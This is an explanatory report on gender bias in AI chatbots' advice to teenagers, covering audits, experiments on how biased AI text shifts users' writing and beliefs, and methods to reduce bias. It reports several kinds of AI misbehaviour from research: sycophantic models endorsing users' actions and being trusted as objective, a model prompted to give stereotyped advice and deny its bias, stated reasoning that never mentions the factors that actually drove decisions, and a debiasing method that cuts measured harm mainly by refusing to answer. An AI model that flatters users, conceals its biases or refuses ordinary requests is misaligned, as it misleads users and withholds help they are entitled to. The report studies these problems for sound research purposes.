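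The testers sensibly used a private browser window so that earlier conversations wouldn't affect the answers. But Demokraatti doesn't report how many prompts they used or how often they repeated them, and the finding about eating disorders depends heavily on both. If the testers asked ten times as a boy and saw no warning, ChatGPT could still be warning boys in about a quarter of its answers. If they asked 100 times and saw no warning, the true rate would very probably be below 3%.

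If the finding is right, boys are missing out on warnings about eating disorders, which makes it one of the more worrying findings in either report. Eating disorders are more common in girls, so a model that has to guess who is at risk might warn only them. But leaving out the warning could delay help for a boy who is starving himself, whereas an unnecessary warning takes only a few seconds to read.

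The survey of 100 people adds little. More than half of them used AI for emotional support, compared with 11% to 15% in the larger surveys described earlier. Even in a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about 10 points, far too small to explain the difference, so the respondents or the question must have been unusual. Most respondents were positive about AI, especially for homework, but wanted stronger protection. The survey covered use and attitudes, so neither organisation's work shows whether a girl who reads about nursing becomes more likely to choose it.

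### Which findings have other support

The career findings have the most support. They match the audits by Dai and colleagues and by Shailya and colleagues. *Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024), an academic audit of an older version of ChatGPT, is an even closer match. It used typical girls' and boys' names with ages from 10 to 16, in four languages and school systems, and found large, statistically significant differences between girls and boys in the share of career suggestions in science, technology, engineering and maths. The direction of the bias is therefore fairly certain, though LLYC's "twice" and "three times" are rough estimates at best.

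Plan International's finding on pay agrees with every large audit of salary advice, but the evidence on first jobs comes only from older models.

LLYC also reports that models tend to validate women in a conflict and correct men. Its evidence comes from the mismatched profiles, but Si and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested matched conflicts. Their results also make it plausible that models use a warmer, more personal tone with girls, as LLYC claims.

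The results on sport have weaker support. The two organisations used different questions and different versions of ChatGPT, and both found that chatbots recommend more vigorous activity to boys than to girls. The academic audits covered earlier did not test this.

Each of the remaining findings comes from a single report. LLYC found that girls hear more about outside support and clothes, while boys hear more about listening and social pressure. Plan International found the difference in eating-disorder warnings. The clothes result is the strongest of these because it has published percentages that agree across models.

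### An audit that could settle the rest

A better audit could test these claims with about as many answers as LLYC collected. Researchers would name five outcomes in advance: outside support, listening, sport, clothes and eating-disorder warnings. With five tests, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold for each from 5% to 1%.

Smaller gaps take more answers to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one for sport in Spanish (21% against 10%), the auditors would need about 250 answers per gender. For GPT-5.1's gap on clothes (13% against 9%), they would need about 1,400. They could get 1,400 by asking 28 questions 50 times each, with half of the users aged 16 and half aged 22. Testing three models with three versions of each question (girl, boy and no gender given) would take 12,600 answers, compared with the 14,640 in LLYC's two main sets. The results would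 apply only to those 28 questions, so it would help if teenagers wrote them.

An audit should include a male and a female version of each profile, such as a single father and a single mother with the same problem, or a boy and a girl facing the same accusation of harassment. The comparison should exclude profiles that have no close equivalent, such as "incel".

The question about weight should be asked in two versions, each posed as a boy and as a girl. In one, the teenager has no symptoms, and in the other, the teenager skips meals and is terrified of gaining weight. If ChatGPT warns boys with symptoms as often as girls with symptoms, the difference Plan International found is about how cautious to be with teenagers who have none. If it warns those boys less often, it is failing to warn some who need help.

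Whoever scores the answers shouldn't know the user's gender, and should record what the advice is rather than count words, since "you don't need to go to the gym" contains the word "gym" but doesn't recommend going. Gender is harder to hide in Spanish, where many adjectives change with the gender of the person described. The same grammar lets auditors signal it naturally, because a girl who writes that she is tired ("cansada") reveals her gender without mentioning it.

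Finally, the auditors should repeat part of the test in the chatbot's app with accounts registered to teenagers, including some accounts with a history of ordinary chats, because a test in a private window leaves out the effect of memory.

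## Whether biased advice changes what people believe and choose

An audit records what a chatbot writes, but a biased answer changes someone's life only if someone acts on it. If a chatbot leaves engineering off a 17-year-old girl's list of degrees, the omission matters if she believes the list covers her best options and applies for nursing when she would otherwise have applied for engineering. The effect also has to last. If a teacher suggests engineering a week later and she applies for it after all, the chatbot's answer didn't change her final choice.

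Not everyone who reads advice acts on it, so the effect on choices is usually smaller than the gap in the advice. In the invented audit described earlier, the model recommended engineering in 30% of answers to the boy and 21% of answers to the girl. If one in ten students who read such a recommendation applied because of it, the 9-point gap would mean 0.9 fewer applicants per 100 girls. That is a small change in any one girl's chance of applying, but if 300,000 girls asked the same chatbot, 2,700 fewer would apply.

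Researchers have tested the middle of this chain best. Several experiments show that biased text can change what people write and think, at least briefly. Fewer test whether people act on it, and the longest experiment covered here lasted three weeks. In most of these experiments, the researchers deliberately made the AI biased, so the effects are probably larger than an ordinary chatbot would produce.

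### The student writing experiment

Hossain and colleagues at Brac University in Bangladesh ran the most direct test of whether a chatbot's gender bias carries over into the career advice people write. They recruited 123 undergraduates, mostly in their final year, with an average age of 23. Each wrote a career plan for one invented graduate, naming a suitable career and describing the graduate's strengths, preferred way of working and likely difficulties.

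The graduate was described in one of four short biographies, each with a male and a female version that differed only in name and pronouns. Every biography combined two experiences that suggest leadership or independence with two that suggest helping others. For example, one graduate had been president of the debate club and had tutored first-year students in statistics.

Forty students wrote without AI, 41 used a neutral assistant and 42 used a biased one. Both assistants were Llama 3.3 70B with different system prompts. The biased prompt told the model to treat men as naturally driven and women as naturally supportive, to suggest stereotyped jobs to each, and to deny being biased if asked. The students worked in a lab where they couldn't open another chatbot. Those with an assistant sent it between 3 and 15 messages and wrote the final text themselves.

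In the table, the agency score is the share of sentences that stress goals, independence and achievement. The last column shows how many plans recommended a job that matches the stereotype for the graduate's gender.

| Assistant | Agency score: men | Agency score: women | Gap | Stereotyped job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 | 45.0% |
| Neutral | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 | 39.0% |
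| Biased | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 | 71.4% |

The gap was widest with the biased assistant because students described women in weaker terms, while their descriptions of men changed little. The recommended jobs also changed more for women. Women got a female-stereotyped job in 15% of the plans written with the neutral assistant and 70% of those written with the biased one. For men, the share of male-stereotyped jobs rose from 62% to 74%.

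The students passed on only some of the bias. When the biased model wrote plans by itself, it gave 93.5% of women a female-stereotyped job, and the gap in agency in its plans was 0.343.

The comparison between the two assistants is the most reliable part of the result, and the comparison with students who had no AI is less certain. Women's agency scores were significantly lower with the biased assistant than without AI, but the difference in the gender gap between those two groups (0.125) could be due to chance. The published averages and spreads imply that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 9% of the time. The difference in stereotyped jobs passes the usual 5% significance threshold, but not the stricter threshold under a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons.

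### What the experiment implies for ordinary chatbots

The researchers wrote the bias into the system prompt, so the experiment shows that a strongly biased assistant can influence students' writing, but not how much an ordinary chatbot does. Most audits of ordinary advice find weaker bias, so the effect of an ordinary chatbot on writing is probably smaller.

The students were also advising an invented graduate. They knew nothing about this person beyond a few sentences, and they had nothing to lose by accepting a suggestion. A student planning her own career knows much more about herself and has a reason to be careful, so she should be harder to influence. However, a 16-year-old who has no idea what she would be good at may depend on a chatbot more than these students did.

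The neutral assistant may have reduced stereotyping, since its group had the smallest gap and the fewest stereotyped jobs. But neither result differs significantly from that of the students without AI, and under a looser definition of a stereotyped job, the neutral assistant's group had slightly more of them than the students without AI. The gap shrank mainly because students described men in less agentic terms, not because they described women in more agentic ones. The assistant's prompt also told it not to suggest stereotypical jobs based on gender, so it wasn't an ordinary chatbot.

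If the neutral assistant did help, it's because people's own advice isn't neutral. Students without AI also described men in more agentic terms than women with identical biographies, though the gap was barely statistically significant. The harm a biased chatbot does therefore depends on what the student would have written, or heard from someone else, without it.

### Writing assistants that change opinions

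A career plan may not reflect what its writer believes. Other experiments have measured beliefs directly, though on public issues rather than personal choices. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant influenced both their posts and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

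Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with two experiments, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes them. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. As some of them typed, GPT-3.5 suggested phrases of about 24 words that favoured the tests. On a five-point scale, this group's opinions ended up nearly half a point more favourable to the tests than those of people who wrote without help. A third group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, which had a weaker effect.

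About 30% of the people who saw the suggestions didn't accept any, yet their opinions shifted too. This suggests that ignoring biased suggestions doesn't fully protect a user. This evidence is weaker than the main result because people chose whether to accept suggestions, so those who accepted none may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who wrote with biased suggestions from GPT-4 shifted towards the AI's position, while the control group's opinions didn't change.

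The researchers don't know why this happens, but Dolan reports three possible explanations. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, infer their opinions from what they wrote, or find the AI's arguments easier to recall. Any of these could also apply when people write about themselves, though this is speculation because nobody in these experiments did so. For example, a girl who uses a chatbot to write a university application, and accepts several sentences about how warm and supportive she is, might come to see herself that way.

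It is also unclear whether personal beliefs are easier to change than political ones. Many adults have held a view on the death penalty for years, while a 16-year-old girl may never have thought about biomedical engineering as a career. That could make her easier to influence, but she also has years of evidence about which subjects she likes.

### When biased suggestions changed little

Biased suggestions don't always make writing more biased. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2024) collected 2,865 short stories that 414 people wrote on a phone. For 340 participants, a predictive keyboard suggested words that either fitted a stereotype, such as "he" for a doctor, or went against it. The other 74 had no suggestions.

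The table shows how many stories had a male character for every one that had a female character.

| Character | No suggestions | Stereotyped suggestions | Counter-stereotyped suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Detective's partner | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |

Stereotyped suggestions made no statistically significant difference, even for the president. The ratio rose from 14.7 to 34.3, but judging by the ratios, only three stories in each of those groups had a female president. Counter-stereotyped suggestions did change the stories significantly, though male characters still outnumbered female ones. Hossain and colleagues overstate the study's findings when they cite it as evidence that biased suggestions increase stereotyping.

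The most likely reason for the weak effect is that people's stories were already so stereotyped without help that the suggestions could add little. Single words may also have less influence than longer text. Baumler and Daumé cite earlier research in which paragraph-long suggestions influenced opinions more than shorter ones. The students in the career experiment could ask for whole paragraphs or a complete plan.

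Baumler and Daumé also estimate that if the keyboard suggested a woman for 26.3% of the detectives, women's actual share of the job in the United States in 2023, only 17.7% of the detectives in the stories would be women. For the stories to reach 26.3%, the keyboard would have to suggest a woman about half the time. The researchers assume that the effect grows in a straight line between the two extremes they tested.

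An earlier experiment found no transfer of bias from language models to students' writing, probably because the models' suggestions weren't biased. Wambsganss, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models*, studied 231 students who wrote reviews of business models in German. Three groups, with 139 students in total, got suggestions from GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. One group had no help, and another got general writing advice from a simpler system. Gender bias in the reviews didn't differ significantly between the groups.

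However, the researchers also found no gender bias in the suggestions themselves, even though GPT-2's internal representations were biased. A review of a business model gives a writer far fewer reasons to mention gender than a career plan for a named person does. The experiment didn't test whether the students could resist biased advice.

### Flattering advice and apologies

The best evidence on personal advice comes from research on sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments, published in *Science*, to test how such endorsement affects the people who receive it.

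In the first two studies, participants imagined being in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged the person who posted about it to be in the wrong. They then read an AI-written reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds of messages with a model that either supported or criticised what they had done. The table shows how much higher or lower participants rated themselves, on a scale from 1 to 7, after supportive replies than after critical ones.

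| Conflict | Participants | Being in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined, reply labelled as from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effect was smallest for real conflicts, where people knew the other person and had already formed an opinion. This suggests that experiments with invented people, including the one on career plans, overestimate the effect on people's own decisions.

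The researchers also had participants write a letter to the other person. About 75% of those who got critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got supportive ones. A letter is closer to real behaviour than a rating, but writing one for researchers is easier than apologising to a friend.

The experiments had no neutral reply to compare with, because participants tended to read attempts at neutrality as support. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than from flattery making them less willing.

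These experiments tested flattery that any user can receive, not bias between groups. They still matter for biased advice because the audits of relationship advice found that models put the full blame on men 23 percentage points more often than on women in intimate conflicts. If this difference in blame had the same effect as the difference between critical and supportive replies in the live chat, women would end up about 0.1 points less willing than men to repair the relationship (0.23 × 0.49). This small average effect would be concentrated in the conflicts where the user's gender changed the verdict. No experiment described here has tested it.

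### Why users don't notice

None of the 42 students who used the biased career assistant reported anything unusual about its suggestions, but the question was optional, which weakens this as evidence that they noticed nothing. They rated the assistant's influence on the career they recommended at 3.50 out of 5, compared with 3.71 among students who used the neutral assistant. They knew the assistant had influenced them but apparently didn't realize it had pushed them towards a stereotype.

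Each student saw only one biography, so none could compare the advice for a man with the advice for a woman. A plan that praises a woman's tutoring but omits her time as president of the debate club contains nothing false, so a reader would need the plan for the man with the same biography to notice the omission. People who ask a chatbot about their own future have the same problem because they usually see only one answer, and even an auditor may need hundreds to tell a 9-point gap from chance.

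A stereotyped answer can also seem right because it matches what the user expects. Baumler and Daumé found that people overrode counter-stereotyped suggestions much more often than stereotyped ones. They also cite studies of systems that recommend college majors and careers, in which participants generally preferred gender-biased recommendations to corrected ones. A user who looks for suspicious advice may therefore reject the fairer answer.

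Advice that agrees with the user has a similar effect. Participants in the *Science* experiments often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the second experiment, the flattering reply had more influence on people who thought the adviser was more objective. People trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

Warnings have had mixed results. In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that "nothing helped". Most participants considered the assistant reasonable and balanced, and denied that it had influenced them.

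Other experiments are more encouraging. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they perceived it as politically biased. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which people classified items with help from a biased AI. In two, warnings made people follow the biased recommendations less often. In the third, warned participants still followed the AI's mistakes while it was helping them, but copied its bias less when they later worked alone.

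The type of task may explain the difference. Someone debating with a chatbot can discount its arguments, and someone classifying items can check the AI's answer against what they see. People using autocomplete, however, write the biased sentences as their own. A girl reading a list of degrees may have less information to help her correct for bias than any of these people, because a general warning about bias wouldn't tell her which degree is missing.

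### Are teenagers worse at noticing?

These experiments don't show whether teenagers notice bias less often than adults. Hossain and colleagues accepted only students aged 18 or over, the youngest age group in Baumler and Daumé's study was 18 to 25, and Cheng and colleagues' participants had an average age of 38.

Adults noticed so little of the bias that teenagers could hardly notice much less. Age may matter more for how strongly people respond to bias they miss, because teenagers have less experience to check advice against. Many teenagers also consider chatbots unbiased, and perceived objectivity made flattery more influential in one of the *Science* experiments. If that finding holds for teenagers, their trust would make them easier to influence, though those who also ask a parent or friend may hear a different answer.

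Researchers could test whether teenagers miss biased advice because of their age or because they have nothing to compare it with. They could show teenagers and adults the same answers, some of them biased, first one at a time and then in pairs written for users who differ only in gender. If both groups missed the bias in single answers but saw it in pairs, the problem would be the missing comparison rather than age.

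### Do the effects last?

People often change their minds when an AI disagrees with them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer in about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. The influence appeared within seconds, but the judgement had no consequences for anyone's life.

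Evidence is mixed on whether the influence outlasts the AI's help. The classification experiments suggest that people can learn a bias from an AI and repeat it without help. By contrast, Baumler and Daumé cite a study of bids for rental homes in which the AI's explanations made people's decisions more biased against Black hosts, but the effect disappeared once the AI stopped making suggestions.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), the longest experiment covered here, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some talked about personal matters, such as their relationships, with an AI that flattered them, challenged them or stayed neutral, and the rest had no AI to talk to. People generally preferred to take personal matters to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the group with the flattering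 AI than in the group with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and persisted to the end, and the paper links it mainly to people feeling that the AI understood them.

This effect is small, and people were using the AI throughout, so the result doesn't show what happens after they stop. It could still matter for biased advice, because someone who relies more on a chatbot and less on friends has fewer chances to hear about other options.

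### Real choices of course, job or partner

*Tailored to you* (2026) summarises a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked with an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships. The summary covers advice in general, so it doesn't show whether biased advice led women and men to do different things. Self-reports can also exaggerate an AI's influence, since a person who was already planning to apply for a job may say they followed the advice to apply.

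None of the experiments in this section followed anyone's real choice of course, job or partner. The closest evidence comes from two studies described earlier that didn't involve chatbots. Suggesting a figure to candidates on Hired.com closed the gender gap in requested salaries, and telling Italian pension advisers about their bias narrowed the gap in their clients' choices. Both results suggest that changing a recommendation can change important decisions. But a pre-filled salary figure is easier to accept than a chatbot's suggestion, and a pension adviser may have more authority than a chatbot.

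A study of real choices would have to be large. Suppose that 10% of girls would apply for engineering after fair advice and 8% after biased advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need to follow about 3,200 girls in each group until they applied.

Researchers also couldn't ethically give thousands of teenagers deliberately worsened advice. They could give one group an ordinary chatbot and the other a version corrected for gender bias, then compare the applications. If they first measured the difference in bias between the two versions, they could estimate how much of a gender gap in advice carries over into choices.

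## Methods for reducing bias in the model and the prompt

The simplest remedy is a sentence in the prompt that tells the model not to be biased. Users can add it, and developers can put it in the system prompt. Other methods change the information the model receives about the user, or change the model itself. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on yes-or-no decisions and factual questions, so there is less evidence about how well they work on open-ended advice.

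### Telling the model to ignore identity

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested instructions to ignore a person's identity on GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model. They used 65 scenarios that called for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each scenario had eight versions that stated the person's gender and race, and a blind version that stated neither. If an instruction works, the model's answers to the eight versions should move closer to its answer to the blind version.

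They moved further away. The table shows the average distance between the two, measured in the natural logarithm of the odds of a yes, so a distance of 1.34 means the odds changed by a factor of nearly 4.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Estimate your answer if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

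The instructions reduced some of the differences between groups, but they also shifted the answers for everyone, often towards yes. A model that is nearly certain can move a long way on this scale without changing its decision, so the distances probably exaggerate the practical effect.

Sometimes the correction produced the opposite bias. In a scenario about a scholarship, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants by default. When it had to estimate what it would have decided without knowing their gender, it favoured female applicants by a wider margin. In personal disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates over cleaning, GPT-4.1 sided with the user too often on average, but when instructed not to be sycophantic, it sided against the user too often.

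Asking a model to consider diversity doesn't reliably reduce bias either. In their hiring tests, Gerszberg and colleagues added a line telling models to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion, but it didn't consistently reduce bias. With the line in place, Mistral offered women in consulting 89 cents for every dollar it offered men, the widest pay gap they found in any industry. Chance may have contributed to that gap, since it is the most extreme result from many combinations of model, industry and prompt. One Llama 2 model was up to three times as likely to hire women as men under one of the prompts meant to reduce bias. These models are old, but tests of newer ones also give mixed results.

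The effect of a prompt on bias can depend on the model. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) tested models for bias against speakers of African American English. Telling the models to reason step by step reduced the bias in Claude Haiku and Phi-4 Mini but increased it in Llama 3.2.

An instruction that works in a simple test can fail in a realistic one. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models screen CVs under four anti-bias instructions. With short prompts, the gaps in interview rates between groups were close to zero. When the researchers added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, Mistral's gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6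 to 9 points. A chatbot with a long system prompt and a memory of earlier chats also has much more context than a simple test provides, so developers should include that context when they test their instructions.

Asking the model for its reasons doesn't expose the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 CVs when only the candidate's race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned these.

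### Supplying facts and asking about goals

It is better to use the prompt to supply facts that the model would otherwise guess. In the counselling audit by Adamczyk and colleagues, the average gap was nearly three times smaller with concrete figures, such as grades, than with vague descriptions. This method needs no access to the model's internals, and it improves the advice even when there is no bias to remove.

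Giving the model more facts helps most when the bias comes from guessing. Si and colleagues tested relationship conflicts in which both versions of the story had the same details, yet the models blamed men more. More facts wouldn't necessarily fix this bias, because the models judged the same facts differently depending on gender.

Facts about a person can also reveal their race or gender. Karvonen and Marks removed names from CVs and added membership of a university's alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The universities differ in other ways, but a correction aimed specifically at race greatly reduced the gap, which suggests race was part of the reason. A student who names her girls' school may reveal her gender in the same way.

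Many users don't know which facts matter, so a chatbot could ask about their goals before it advises them. No published experiment seems to have tested whether this makes advice more equal. Asking should help when the model would otherwise assume that a woman wants flexible hours and a man wants shares in the company. But the questions could be biased too, if a chatbot asks a girl whether she wants to help people and a boy how much he wants to earn, then gives each advice that follows from the answer. Asking everyone the same questions would prevent this.

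Goals are also harder for young users to state than grades. A 16-year-old may not know what she wants, or may have ruled out engineering because nobody ever suggested it. If a chatbot only helps her pursue the goals she already has, it will reproduce the influences that shaped them. It could reduce this problem by asking which activities she enjoys, rather than which job she wants, and by suggesting a few options she hasn't mentioned.

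### Removing identity from the request

Another method is to delete the user's identity before the model answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, built a system that does this in three steps:

1. One program finds statements of identity, such as "I am a senior citizen", and a language model decides whether each one affects what a correct answer must contain.
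2. A model rewrites the request without the irrelevant statements, and the chatbot answers the rewritten version.
3. If the developer wants a personal touch, a model adjusts the style of the answer for the user. A final check makes sure that the meaning hasn't changed.

The researchers tested the first two steps on three models, using 18 identities and four sets of questions on factual accuracy, general knowledge, handling of ambiguity and refusal of dangerous requests. The steps reduced differences in performance between identities by 77% on average, and accuracy stayed about the same as when users gave no identity. A plain instruction not to use the user's identity was much less consistent, and it increased the differences by 32% on dangerous requests.

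The original differences were fairly small, however. On one test of factual accuracy, Llama 3.3's scores for the 18 identities were all within 3.8 percentage points of each other. The tests didn't cover advice on life decisions, where it is harder to decide whether an identity matters.

In a check of 500 rewritten requests, people agreed with 98.8% of the system's rewrites. In one error, the system deleted "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair, which changed the question. In another, it kept "I am a full-time worker" in a question about whether Americans work longer hours than they used to.

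Race and gender have to be removed before the model sees the request. Christian and Mazor also tried showing a model the full scenario, then a version without race or gender, and telling it to consider only the second. The differences between groups were no longer significant, but the answers were still far from those given when the model never saw race or gender (3.81 for Qwen and 7.25 for GPT-4.1).

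Letting the model consult a fresh copy of itself that saw only the version of the prompt without race or gender worked better. Both models usually adopted the copy's answer, and the significant differences between groups disappeared. But in that test the researchers had removed the race and gender details themselves. When GPT-4.1 was told to ignore identity and had to remove the details and consult a copy on its own, it did so only 24% of the time, and a third of the requests it sent still contained gendered pronouns. A developer would therefore do better to build the deletion into the chatbot's software than to rely on the model to start it.

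Deleting users' stated identities from a chat leaves indirect cues, such as the topics they discuss. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) took real chat histories from people who had reported their age, gender and other traits, and added a question at the end, such as what salary to request. The topic of the earlier conversation predicted a model's advice better than the user's age or gender did. For example, the suggested salary depended on whether the person had been chatting about travel or looking for a job. Since different groups tend to discuss different topics, they can receive different advice even if the model never infers who the users are. The statistically significant salary gaps between groups were small, averaging about $360 between the groups furthest apart, but suggestions could differ by up to $20,000 between individual conversations.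 A chatbot could avoid this by answering salary questions without access to old chats, though it would then lose useful facts, such as the user's experience.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* found that bias varies with the kind of demographic cue, so a developer also needs to test a fix on each kind separately.

### One request in three versions

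The requests and answers in this table are invented illustrations, not output from a real model.

| Version | Request | What the model has to guess | Illustrative answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | "I'm Emily. What should I study at university?" | Marks, interests, budget and location, with a name that suggests she is a girl | Psychology, nursing or English |
| Name removed | "What should I study at university?" | Marks, interests, budget and location, with no clue about the student | Business, computer science or psychology |
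| Facts added | "I expect As in maths and biology and a B in chemistry. I like building things and working with people. I need to live at home in Leeds to save money. What should I study?" | How much she cares about salary, and whether she would enjoy research | Biomedical engineering, physiotherapy or medical physics, within commuting distance of Leeds |

If the prompt gives only Emily's name, most of the model's answer has to come from associations with girls called Emily, which may include assumptions about class and ethnicity as well as gender.

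Without the name, the model would give Emily and her brother the same range of answers, but those answers might not suit either of them. The model has to assume a typical student, who may resemble some users much more than others. In the Indian audit of financial advice, people who gave no caste got almost the same estimates as people from the most advantaged category. Similarly, a student from a poor family who removes every sign of her background might get advice meant for someone with more money.

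The third version gives the model good reasons to choose some degrees over others. If Emily put her name back in, the name would have less influence, because the model no longer has to guess her marks or interests. It could still affect the ranking of degrees that fit the facts equally well, so a model might put physiotherapy first for Emily and biomedical engineering first for her brother.

### Training on matched pairs

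Developers can also train a model to treat matched requests alike. This is difficult because ordinary training can have the opposite effect, as Demir, Shen and colleagues found in research at Meta (*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, 2026).

Researchers built 2,582 pairs of requests that differed only in whether they mentioned a woman or a man, or a Black or a White person. They then gave a small Qwen model a common kind of post-training, in which the model writes 16 answers to each request, a second model called a reward model scores them, and the first model learns to write more answers like the high-scoring ones. This training made the answers more helpful but lowered scores on all four measures of equal treatment, which covered the content of the advice, the ability it assumed, its tone, and unrequested comments about race or gender.

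The reward model was part of the cause. It scored answers higher when they were paired with the request they had been written for, which caused harm because the language model could earn higher scores by tailoring its answers to gender. The reward model also had a stronger preference for requests about men, scoring identical answers higher 74% of the time if the request mentioned a man rather than a woman. That preference does no harm by itself, because the training compares only answers to the same request.

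The researchers' most successful method compares the two sets of answers directly. It takes the answers written for the man, swaps words such as "he" and "she" so that they refer to a woman, and scores both sets as replies to the woman's request:

gap = mean score of the answers written for the woman − mean score of the man's answers, reworded for her

The training then adjusts the rewards to shrink this gap, and does the same with the man's request. Scoring both sets against one request matters because a reward model's scores for different requests aren't on a common scale.

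The resulting model scored highest for equal treatment and was about as helpful as the one with ordinary training. However, the method only slowed the growth of bias. None of the four methods tested kept the model as even-handed as it had been before the reward training.

Equal scores also don't guarantee equal advice. If the reward model scores nursing and engineering equally, a model could recommend one to every girl and the other to every boy without creating a gap in scores. The researchers' evaluation might miss this too, because it showed the model judges one answer at a time and they had to infer what the other person would have been told.

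A more direct method trained the model to give each next word the same probability in both versions. It did well on multiple-choice tests but much worse on open-ended answers, which showed problems that a multiple-choice test would have missed. In one pair, a Black user and a White user each asked how to reach a long-term savings goal. Both answers recommended automatic transfers and an emergency fund, and both included doubtful statistics. The Black user was also told about Black-led financial institutions and church workshops, while the White user was told that race has no bearing on saving.

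### Adjusting the model's internal representations

The deepest method changes the numbers a model computes while it reads and writes. Karvonen and Marks first recorded these numbers, called activations, for texts about men and texts about women. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, which works like an axis with "male" at one end and "female" at the other. While the model is working, the method moves every activation to the midpoint of that axis:

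new activation = old activation − (position on the axis − midpoint) × direction of the axis

If texts about men average 3 on the axis and texts about women average −1, the midpoint is 1. Activations at 2.7 and −1.4 would both move to 1, so the model could no longer use that axis to tell them apart. The method does this in every layer and for every piece of text, and it uses a second axis for race.

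This method reduced the gaps in four open models from as much as 11 points to less than 2.5 in the realistic CV tests where anti-bias instructions had failed. It also worked when the only clue to race was a university, even though the researchers had found the axes using different texts. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. A cruder version that set the position to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

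Only someone with access to a model's internals can use this method, so users of a commercial chatbot depend on its developer to apply it. The researchers tested it on hiring decisions, with two genders and two races. Its effect on open-ended advice is unknown.

Earlier research on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, gives a reason for caution. Researchers tried to remove gender bias from embeddings, for example by making "nurse" no closer to "she" than to "he", but in 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that this mostly hid the bias. "Nurse" was still close to words such as "receptionist" and "teacher", and a simple program could still identify which words had been stereotypically female.

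A low score on one measure of bias therefore doesn't prove that the association is gone. Karvonen and Marks's method passed a harder test, since it reduced bias in decisions that weren't used to build it. But they didn't try to remove every association, and a model that no longer uses gender directly might still react to hobbies or school subjects that are more common among girls.

Chatbots can have similarly hidden associations. In a small pilot in *BiAxisBias* (2026), three models rejected five stereotypes whenever they were asked about them directly, but chose the stereotyped option in 14 of 15 scenario-based tests. The researchers had picked these stereotypes because the two kinds of question gave different results, so the pilot shows that this can happen but not how often. A developer who tests a fix by asking the model whether it agrees with a stereotype could easily conclude that the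 fix worked when it hadn't.

### When identity should change the answer

A model that gave everyone identical answers would pass every audit in this field, but it would sometimes be less useful. It would not tell a girl with high marks in maths about a scholarship for women in engineering. Someone with a controlling partner might need a women-only refuge or a helpline for men, depending on their gender.

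A model can also reduce harmful content by saying very little. In one test of open-ended writing in *Debias It Yourself* (2026), the most effective methods reduced a harm score from 0.96 to 0.08 or less on a scale from 0 to 6. One of these raised the refusal score from 0.10 to 1.94 out of 2 and cut the score for specific content from 1.66 to 0.34. A milder method kept the refusal score at 0.10 but reduced harm only to 0.76, so measuring bias alone would favour the model that barely answers.

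A workable test is that a user's identity may change the model's answer only when the user raises it or a fact about the world makes it relevant, though both conditions need some care.

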